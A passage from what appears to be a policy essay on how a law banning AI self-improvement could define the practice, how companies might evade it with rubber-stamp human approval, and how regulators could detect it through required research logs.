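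The definition would still be hard to get right. Engineers at AI companies already use AI in their research, so a ban on any help from AI would disrupt the whole industry. A ban on research with no human involved would be easy to evade, since a company could have an employee approve whatever the AI suggested. If the AI suggested 1,000 changes a day and the employee spent ten seconds on each, the job would take under three hours, and the employee would not understand many of the changes. A useful rule has to fall somewhere between the two, perhaps by requiring people to choose the experiments and to be able to explain the results.

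Like contraceptive use under Connecticut's old ban, AI self-improvement would be hard to detect because it would happen in private. It would take place on a company's own computers before anything reached the public, so the evidence would have to come from the company's records or staff. Reading a company's research logs is much less offensive than searching a couple's bedroom, and Congress could require the largest developers to keep such logs. Detecting self-improvement in China would be far harder, because much of this research needs too few chips for satellites to notice.

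Somebody would also have to decide what counts as self-improvement. If the skinny bill set no standard and named no new body, the decision might fall to an existing office such as Lutnick's, and companies could again learn from a letter what the law forbids.
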